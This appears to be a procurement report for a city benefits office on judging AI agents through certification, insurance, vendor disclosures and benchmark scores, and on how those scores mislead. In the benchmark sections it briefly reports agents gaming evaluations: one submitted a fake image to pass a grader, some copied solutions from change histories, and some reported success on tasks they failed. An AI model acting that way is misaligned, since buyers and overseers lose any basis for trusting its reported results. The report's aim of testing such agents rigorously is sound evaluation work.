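AIUC-1 comes closest of the four to what a buyer of agents needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. It has 51 requirements, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026).

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps the vendor fix them. It then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data, made-up answers and unsafe tool calls. Schellman, the audit firm where Sigman works, says these tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios. Finally, an auditor from Schellman or another firm reviews the evidence.

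These tests could reveal weaknesses that a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate would miss. The office should ask whether AIUC scored the agent's actions or only its replies, because Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that models that refuse harmful requests in text don't reliably avoid harmful tool calls. Resisting attacks also doesn't show that an agent does its job well, since it could ignore every hidden instruction in a claimant's letter and still misread the city's benefit rules.

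The scope of a certificate can also be narrow. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A certificate for an agent that only answers questions would be a poor guide to a version that issues refunds. A vendor can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. Zeltser also advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

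The more serious weakness is AIUC's conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses the auditor, so audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies inflated the ratings of the companies that paid them.

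AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Stan reports that the cover comes through Lloyd's of London, so a buyer should ask how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself. The smaller its share, the weaker its reason to be strict.

Established institutions have nonetheless begun to support AIUC-1. BSI, the British standards organization, offers audits of a vendor's operational controls, as described in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Three national bodies have accredited BSI to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation doesn't extend to AIUC-1. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*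 (2026) reports that the partners call it a comprehensive, independent review of business risk. The combination could save buyers from comparing separate reports, but AIUC has a stake in the result, so the review is less independent than the partners claim.

### Can insurance put a price on the risk?

Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that insurers did not design conventional policies for AI agents and that disputes over them may already be forming. Some insurers now offer separate cover. Stan describes customers of AIUC-1-certified agents as insured against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. But *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, about a company that sells voice agents, presents certification as making a vendor eligible for a policy. A buyer should therefore read the policy to see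 who can claim, for which losses and up to what amount.

The case for insurance is that the insurer must put a price on the risk and loses money if the price is too low. An insurer that expects many claims will charge more, demand better safeguards or refuse cover. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that this has worked before, when insurers helped create safety tests for electrical appliances and crash tests for cars. The adviser Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit".

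The main objection is that insurers have little data on losses from agents. To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know roughly how often losses occur and how large they are. Suppose the benefits office's agent issues 20,000 refunds a year and each wrong refund costs $300. An error rate of one in 1,000 would cost $6,000 a year, and one in 100 would cost $60,000. A small trial can't reliably distinguish these rates, and the vendor may replace the model before the insurer has enough experience to price the risk well.

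Insurers could also face many losses at once, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. House fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, but if an update makes a shared model worse at reading letters, many customers could claim in the same week. An insurer might respond with a high premium or a long list of exclusions, and either could make the cover poor value.

Even an accurate premium could mislead a benefits office, because it reflects what the insurer expects to pay out. Claimants who wrongly lose a benefit may never find out why, and few could afford to sue, so the premium could be low even if the agent was doing a lot of harm.

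### How public buyers differ

A company can privately agree to pay more in exchange for a higher liability cap, but equal treatment rules give a public buyer much less freedom to do this. Cities that buy together could gain some of a large company's bargaining power, though each would still need its own tests.

Companies can also keep their evaluations private. Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and may do the same with the results of simulated attacks. A city often has to release contracts and evaluation records on request, with exceptions that vary by place, so a vendor may show a city less than it shows a bank. But publishing results also lets other cities learn from them. The office could say in its solicitation that it will publish error rates but withhold details that would help an attacker, as far as the law allows.

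The largest difference between private and public buyers is in whom their agents harm. A shop can treat some wrong refunds as a cost of doing business, and annoyed customers can go elsewhere. The city might be able to afford the same errors, but a claimant who doesn't receive a payment may be unable to pay the rent, and has no other benefits office to turn to. The city won't lose customers when its agent performs badly, so it lacks one of the signals that would push a company to fix the agent. Waters and Miller argue that public buyers of high-risk AI have a duty to the public, and they warn about automation that leaves citizens without a remedy.

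### What the benefits office can borrow

The office can easily reuse the questionnaire by putting it in the solicitation, so that every bidder answers the same questions, and writing the winner's answers into the contract, so that a false answer has consequences. A paid trial also works if every finalist gets the same cases, time and payment. The office should also publish its proposed service levels in advance, including limits on wrong payments and downtime.

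Certificates deserve less weight. It is reasonable to require a SOC 2 Type 2 report from a vendor that will hold sensitive files, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts modestly in a vendor's favour. The office could accept AIUC-1 results as evidence of how well an agent resists attacks if the certified agent has the same model, tools and permissions as the one on offer. It shouldn't make AIUC-1 compulsory. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative by one small company, and requiring it would give that company influence over who can bid for public work.

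Insurance is worth requiring so that the city can recover money. The policy should cover wrong payments and unauthorized changes to records as well as data breaches, and the city should be able to claim on it. The office should test just as thoroughly when a vendor has insurance.

The office cannot copy private companies in making concessions to a favoured vendor, because that would break the rules on equal treatment. It also should not accept an error rate just because the errors cost less than the agent saves, since most of the savings would go to the city while claimants would bear much of the harm. The office should set its error limits according to that harm and give claimants a quick way to have a person correct a mistake.

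## How much can a buyer learn from what vendors say about their own products?

Vendors usually tell a buyer what their product is for but rarely how often it fails. Company questionnaires and the documents that M-26-04 requires have the same weakness because they rely on the vendor's own account. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and a buyer can hold a vendor to an answer that is specific enough to check.

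### What vendors wrote when cities asked

The best evidence comes from the AI FactSheet, a form that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies in the US have used. San José's privacy staff had found AI companies hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to start what became the GovAI Coalition, which published the FactSheet in March 2024.

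The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a list of open questions with blank boxes for the answers. The questions cover the product's training data, its test data, the conditions in which it performs poorly and any independent studies of it. One question is "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?"

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 sheets completed by vendors, each with answers to 23 questions, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers separately scored the sheets on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, and settled their disagreements by discussion. One point means little or no relevant information, and three means substantive information. The scores measure how much a reader can learn from a sheet, not whether its claims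 are true.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

In 21 sheets the vendor reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Vendors that did give a score typically described their test data only as internal or proprietary. None of them had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not rerun the test or use it to compare two products.

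A typical claim was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Another vendor, asked about performance, cited a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

The study has limits as a guide to buying agents. The sheets covered many kinds of AI products, including tools for reviewing building permits. All the vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they were probably more forthcoming than most. But they knew that other people could read many of the sheets, and they may tell a serious customer more in private. The figures are good evidence of what a city gets from an open-ended, voluntary form, but weaker evidence of what vendors know.

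### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about public-records laws. One said that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act, and that a competitor could end up with an answer. Others wanted to protect their prompts and methods. Many had built their product on another company's model and could not see how that company had trained it.

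The coalition also gave vendors a reason to advertise by putting completed sheets in a searchable public registry. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked that a sheet was complete, so a vague answer could pass as easily as a precise one.

These reasons explain the lack of information about training data better than the lack of performance results. A company that rents a model can't describe the developer's training data, but it can run its own product on a set of cases and count the errors. Publishing the error rate would reveal very little about the company's prompts. The main drawback for the vendor is that publishing an 8% error rate looks bad beside a competitor's claim of "high accuracy".

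A buyer can remove that disadvantage by making every bidder report the same types of results. It can also let bidders describe their methods in a confidential annex, as far as records law allows. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from a group that researches AI evaluation, recommends such annexes to protect trade secrets while still letting the buyer investigate.

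Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification solely on the sheets, and local governments not to treat a sheet as a technical evaluation. They recommend that agencies use it to start a conversation with the vendor, then add independent audits, trials or tests, and ask other governments about their experience with the product. The advice is sensible, but they did not test whether agencies that follow it buy better products.

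### What the makers of agents publish

The record for agents is similar. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party tests for 23, but the developers of nine had published capability test scores. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had found the same imbalance.

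Thirteen of the 30 agents automate business tasks, and a vendor might adapt one of these for a benefits office. For these 13, Staufer and colleagues found no public information on 66% of the safety items they looked for, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

These figures count what developers published, so they don't show how much testing took place. A developer may have run thorough tests and shared the results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as one designed only for benefits work. If the index lacks information about an agent, a buyer should therefore ask the vendor for it.

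### Why a system card may describe a different product

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent covers made-up answers, fairness, compliance with usage policies, attempts to bypass the agent's safeguards, and dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. A benefits office could learn from such a card which weaknesses the developer knows about, but not the agent's error rate on benefits cases.

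Most companies that sell agents don't develop the models the agents run on. For example, the business software company HubSpot sells agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot adds a safety filter and connections to business data, and each customer then sets the agent's permissions and decides which actions need approval. Agents that start automatically can run without approval. OpenAI's system cards can't describe all these choices, because HubSpot and its customers make them. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its product, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the methods nor the results.

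In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model while disclosing little about the agent. A bidder with an excellent model card could still give its agent a tool that can edit any claimant's file.

The office should therefore ask for the model's card and a dated record of the agent's configuration. TAIRC's list for that record includes the model version, the instructions, the tools, the data sources and any filters a reseller has added. The office should also ask which of these the vendor has changed since its last test.

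### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons as people walk through. Its case shows how much a vendor's claims can differ from what customers experience. The scanners are not AI agents, and the events took place between 2022 and 2024, so the case doesn't show how well current agents perform.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against the scanner company Evolv in November 2024, alleging that it had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the FTC said in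 its complaint that the difference between Evolv's product and a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making claims about its products' performance unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The benefits office could put a similar definition in its own contract.

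New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. Police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alarms. Only 4.29% of scans gave a false alarm, but if the knives account for the other alarms, about nine in ten alarms were false.

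The Legal Aid Society called the programme "objectively a failure", but finding no guns could mean either that the scanners missed them or that nobody was carrying one. To measure how often the scanners missed guns, the police would have had to send testers through with weapons. The police also didn't report how long each scan took or how many officers it required, so the public couldn't use the pilot to check claims about speed and labour costs.

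A benefits office could make the same mistake by letting an agent handle live cases for a month and counting complaints. Many errors would not lead to complaints, so the office needs some cases for which it already knows the right answer.

### Is it still worth asking?

The strongest practical argument for self-disclosure is that it is cheap. A vendor can answer a set of questions once and send the answers to many buyers, and a city with no AI specialists can at least learn that a product was built for another purpose. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of state contracts, Kim and Kesari (2026) want states to require a fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract. They point to San José, where vendors of high-risk systems must complete the FactSheet, and the city then reviews the answers and tests the product.

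Making the sheet compulsory would eliminate blank boxes. It would do less to prevent vague answers, since "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" would still count as an answer. San José's approach looks sound because the city doesn't rely on the sheet alone. Kim and Kesari also want renewal to depend on performance, under the rule "no test, no renewal".

Vendors' answers can also lead to useful conversations. One agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had given an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". Another vendor wrote that it controls bias through a "mandatory human review process". A buyer could ask who does the reviewing, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the system. In a public competition, the benefits office can have such conversations freely during market research. Once bidding opens, it should send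 follow-up questions in writing and give every bidder the same chance to answer.

### Can a buyer hold a vendor to its claims?

The third argument for self-disclosure is that a vendor may have to answer for a false statement. The Evolv case supports this only in part. The FTC's order let some schools cancel their contracts, but it included no refunds. The right to cancel covered only contracts from April 2022 to June 2023 and excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days. Evolv said about 8% of its customers were eligible, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

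The commissioners also disagreed about whether the law allowed this remedy. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, defended it as a way to stop Evolv from holding customers to contracts it had won through misrepresentation. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that it "rewrites existing contracts". A city that buys an agent on the strength of a false claim therefore can't count on the FTC to free it from the contract. Evolv stayed in business after the case and added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

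A buyer has more control over its own contract. Business Law Today (2024) recommends warranties, or contractual promises, about an AI system's performance and accuracy. If a promise is false, the buyer can seek remedies for misrepresentation or breach of warranty. The promise needs to be in the contract itself because many contracts include a clause stating that they replace everything the parties said before signing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the GovAI Coalition released standard contract clauses alongside the FactSheet, so a city doesn't have to draft everything from scratch.

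Even a good warranty may be subject to a liability cap, a lawsuit to enforce it could take years, and any damages would go to the city rather than to claimants.

The threat of liability can also make vendors less informative, because a vague claim is hard to prove false. "90% accuracy in internal testing" might be true of the vendor's test even if the agent failed on half of the buyer's cases. The buyer has to prevent this by specifying the details that every bidder must report and giving no credit for a score without them.

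Buyers can also benefit from asking for promises that a careful vendor can keep. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A vendor may reasonably refuse to guarantee 90% accuracy on cases it has never seen, but it has much less reason to object to guaranteeing that it reported a past test truthfully.

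### How to rewrite "90% accuracy in internal testing"

This claim leaves out almost everything the benefits office would need to check it. "Accuracy" might cover only the agent's replies, not its changes to records and payments. The vendor might also have excluded some cases from the count, as New York's technology office did with its chatbot.

TAIRC recommends recording the version tested, the dates, the data, the scoring rules, the sample size, any exclusions and the types of failure. The office should also ask how many times the vendor ran each case, since agents vary from run to run. The rewritten claim might look like this, with invented figures:

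| Detail | What the vendor reports |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 400 closed refund and address-change cases from two county benefits offices, with no handwritten letters and nothing in Spanish |
| Metric | An attempt is correct only if the final record and payment match the answer that two caseworkers had agreed on |
| Version | Version 3.2 of the agent, with a list of its model, instructions, tools and permissions |
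| Date | September 14–18, 2026 |
| Number of runs | Five attempts at each case, or 2,000 attempts in total |
| Result | 1,800 correct attempts (90%), with 310 of the 400 cases correct all five times |
| Failures | 130 attempts passed to a caseworker unnecessarily, 40 refunds wrongly refused, 20 refunds of the wrong amount and 10 changes to the wrong person's record |

The score is still 90%, but the office now knows that most of the failures only took up staff time. The ten changes to the wrong person's record are far more serious. At the same rate, the agent would make 250 such errors in a year of 50,000 cases. The office also knows that the vendor has no evidence about claimants who write in Spanish.

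The office could then check the claim. Privacy law may stop the vendor from handing over the counties' files, but the vendor could remove the personal details, or the counties could agree to supervise a repeat of the test. The office would pick 50 of the 400 cases at random and watch the vendor run version 3.2 once on each. If the agent's true success rate on these cases is 90%, it should get about 45 right, and it would get 35 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 such tests. A result that low would therefore give the office strong reason to doubt the vendor's report.

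A good result would support the vendor's claim about those 400 cases, but the office would still have to test the agent on its own cases.

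## Can a single headline score support a purchase?

A headline score can help a buyer reject weak agents, but it isn't enough to justify buying one. Suppose a vendor tells the benefits office that its agent scored 90% on a well-known benchmark. This is a better claim than "90% accuracy in internal testing", because the office can look up the benchmark. But a different grader, a bigger budget or a luckier run could have changed the score, sometimes by a lot.

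### How a benchmark produces a score

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, includes 50 tasks set at an airline. Each task gives the agent a simulated customer with a request, such as changing a booking. The environment is a copy of an airline's systems, with a database, a set of ticket rules, and tools for reading and editing records. A scaffold connects the model to those tools. When the agent has finished, a grader, usually a computer program, compares the outcome with the correct one.

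The tester runs each task one or more times and averages the results, so an agent that succeeds on 45 of 50 tasks scores 90%. Some developers instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which raises the score. The benefits office should ignore these scores because its agent has to issue a refund correctly the first time.

### Faulty grading

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to measure, and the grader should pass an attempt only if the agent really completed the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their grading, and all ten had shortcomings in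 how they reported results.

Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the booking unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing also passed these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A test for the benefits office could have the same flaw. If 38 of 100 test claims are invalid, an agent that ignores every claimant might score 38%. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

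Faulty grading can also make an agent look worse than it is. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They therefore used only the other 26, and the agents' accuracy rose. If one bidder reports a score on all 50 tasks and another on the 26 sound ones, the office can't compare the scores, even though both bidders could truthfully label them "τ-bench airline".

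### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents. It has 500 problems from 12 public software projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a repair. Tests that the agent can't see then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark, which the company created in 2024. One is that the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI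 selected problems its model struggled with. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed.

The other reason is contamination, which means that a model has seen test problems or answers during training. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

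Bad tests lower the scores of good agents, while contamination raises the scores of agents whose models have seen the answers. These two flaws don't cancel out, and a buyer can't tell from the total score how much each has affected it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. The best models' scores had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the tests were lax enough to pass incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some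 models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

A procurement rule that named SWE-Bench Pro in March 2026 would therefore have needed rewriting by July. Finding a sound replacement is also difficult. In October the research group Epoch AI reported on eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. A benefits office has little use for coding scores, but a benchmark built from published benefits decisions could be contaminated in the same way.

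### How much of a score is luck?

A benchmark contains only a small sample of the tasks an agent might meet, so even a perfect one leaves room for luck. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true success rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the interval is roughly:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

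If an agent scores 90% on 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 8.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 82% to 98%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 79% to 96%. If the agent scores 90% on 1,000 tasks, the margin is 1.9 points and the interval runs from 88% to 92%.

A score of 90% on 50 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of either 82% or 98%. In a year of 50,000 cases at the benefits office, the agent would fail 9,000 times at the lower rate and 1,000 times at the higher one.

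Small tests also don't reliably show which bidder's agent is better. Suppose one agent completes 45 of 50 tasks and another completes 42. Two agents that each had an 87% chance on every task would differ by three or more tasks almost half the time, so the office would have little reason to prefer the agent that completed 45.

A vendor can't run the same 50 tasks 20 times and claim the confidence interval of a 1,000-task test. Repeated runs show how much the agent's results vary on those tasks, but they don't measure its performance on tasks the vendor left out. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the answer key is wrong or the tasks are unlike the office's cases, a larger test will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

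### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an average score can overstate a model's reliability when a user needs the right answer every time. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 sets of four close variants. The study ran each question six times on 18 models and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. This is a stricter form of pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all of k attempts.

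The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. The gap was much larger for some other models:

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

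Some drop is inevitable, since even a model with a 99% chance of success on every try would get all 16 right only 85% of the time. But the table also shows that models with similar headline scores can differ widely in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

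The figures don't predict how often an agent would mishandle a benefits case. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools. They also kept only questions that at least one of the models used to build the test had answered wrongly, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, so an office whose claimants upload photographs of letters has reason to include such photographs in its own tests.

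### The scaffold and the bill

Two vendors can rent the same model and get different scores from it. One reason is effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.7% on one try at maximum effort and 79.3% at low effort. A vendor could truthfully quote 91.7% and then run the agent at low effort to save money.

Running an agent on a smaller budget than it had in testing could save a considerable amount. Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from nine sets of tests, but it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). At that price, 50,000 benefits cases a year would cost more than $1.3 million. Changing an address should take far less work than a typical task on the index, so the real bill would be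 lower. The office should still ask what each task cost in the vendor's test and whether the agent on offer has the same budget.

A score also depends on the scaffold used to run the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so one model's score from January isn't directly comparable with another's from March. The benchmark's maintainers avoided this problem by running current models through one common scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed this because the AI companies had not reported the scores themselves. A common scaffold allows a fair comparison of models, but it doesn't test the vendor's own scaffold.

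### How fast a score dates

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human graders compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

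By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article. In November it was 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2. A city that ruled out agents because of the first result would have relied on a figure that was too low by a factor of 16 within 13 months, and a public purchase can easily take that long.

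Better models may not account for all of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, used a new scaffold in which a second agent inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. The leading model also had a budget of up to $150 per project because it costs more to run, while the others had $50. The center also tried replacing its human graders with AI. The AI graders put the models in roughly the right order, but they overstated the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model file.

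Results also depend heavily on the type of work. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 93% of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on one try but completes only 41% of the freelance projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2 and five other models on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Even the ranking of models can change with the type of work. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but lost by 167 to 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

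None of these results is a good estimate of how well an agent would do the benefits office's work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with people, which would be much of the agent's work. GDPx, a newer benchmark of professional work, deliberately leaves out government to focus on the fields where its makers expect the most advanced models to matter most (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

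### The case for headline scores

Despite all this, a buyer would be unwise to ignore scores. They cost the office almost nothing, since somebody else has already run the tests. If every bidder's agent takes the same test under the same conditions, the office can compare scores more directly than demonstrations or references. It is also easier for an official to defend rejecting a bid that scored below a published minimum than one whose presentation was unconvincing.

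Scores are useful for identifying large differences. In Humanity's First Exam, the weakest of the 18 models got 68.7% on one try and the strongest got 97.8%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. An office with eight bidders but only enough staff to test three of them properly could reasonably use such a gap to shorten the list.

The main danger of screening is that it might exclude a good product. A small company may have a good benefits agent but no money to run an expensive benchmark, and an agent built for a narrow job may do badly on a general test. The office could let such bidders qualify by completing a short set of its own cases instead, provided it offers every bidder the same choice.

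### What a rule could use a score for

A procurement rule could reasonably require a minimum headline score, say 80%, to enter the competition. On a test of 200 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 70% would pass about one time in 1,000, and one with a true rate of 90% would almost always pass. On a test of 50 tasks, the weaker agent would pass about 8% of the time. That error rate is tolerable for a first screen, because the office will test the agents that pass again, but not for a final decision.

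The rule shouldn't award extra points for each percentage point above the minimum, because small differences may come from luck or spending. It also shouldn't name a benchmark. The office can choose one when it writes the solicitation, after checking for recent audits. It should prefer one with private tasks that developers can't have trained on.

Each score should come with the same details as a vendor's internal test result, such as the date, sample size, exclusions and number of runs. A benchmark score also needs:

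- the version of the benchmark;
- the 95% interval;
- the model, scaffold and effort setting, with a statement of how they differ from the product on offer;
- the average cost and time per task;
- the score that an agent would get by doing nothing.

The office should not use the score to decide what the agent is authorized to do. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A 90% success rate could be good enough for drafting letters that a caseworker will read, but far too low for sending refunds.

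## What do disaggregated results show that an average hides?

Disaggregated results show which tasks an agent fails, whether it fails them every time and how much harm the failures do. Suppose the benefits office tests two agents on the same 100 tasks and both average 90%. The first always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task.

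The office can tell the steady agent from the erratic one only by repeating the tasks. It could then calculate pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k attempts. The steady agent's pass^5 is still 90%, but the erratic agent's is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The office could also calculate outcome consistency, which is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

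| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The score of 0.64 is calculated from the erratic agent's true success rate. With five attempts at each task, luck makes the agent look steadier than it is, and its expected score rises to 0.71. The office therefore shouldn't compare consistency scores from tests with different numbers of runs.

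An agent that consistently fails on the same kind of case is easier to manage than one that fails erratically, even if each fails on about 5,000 of 50,000 similar cases a year. If the consistent agent fails only on handwritten letters, the office can send those to caseworkers and give the agent the rest. The erratic agent could fail on any case, so staff would have to check all 50,000 to find its errors. It would also treat claimants in identical circumstances differently, which a public office would struggle to defend.

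But this advantage depends on recognizing the difficult cases in advance. If the office can't, the steady agent fails the same claimants every time, so trying again doesn't help them. Toloka, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, found in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that retrying a failed task often produces the same wrong answer, while the agent reports success.

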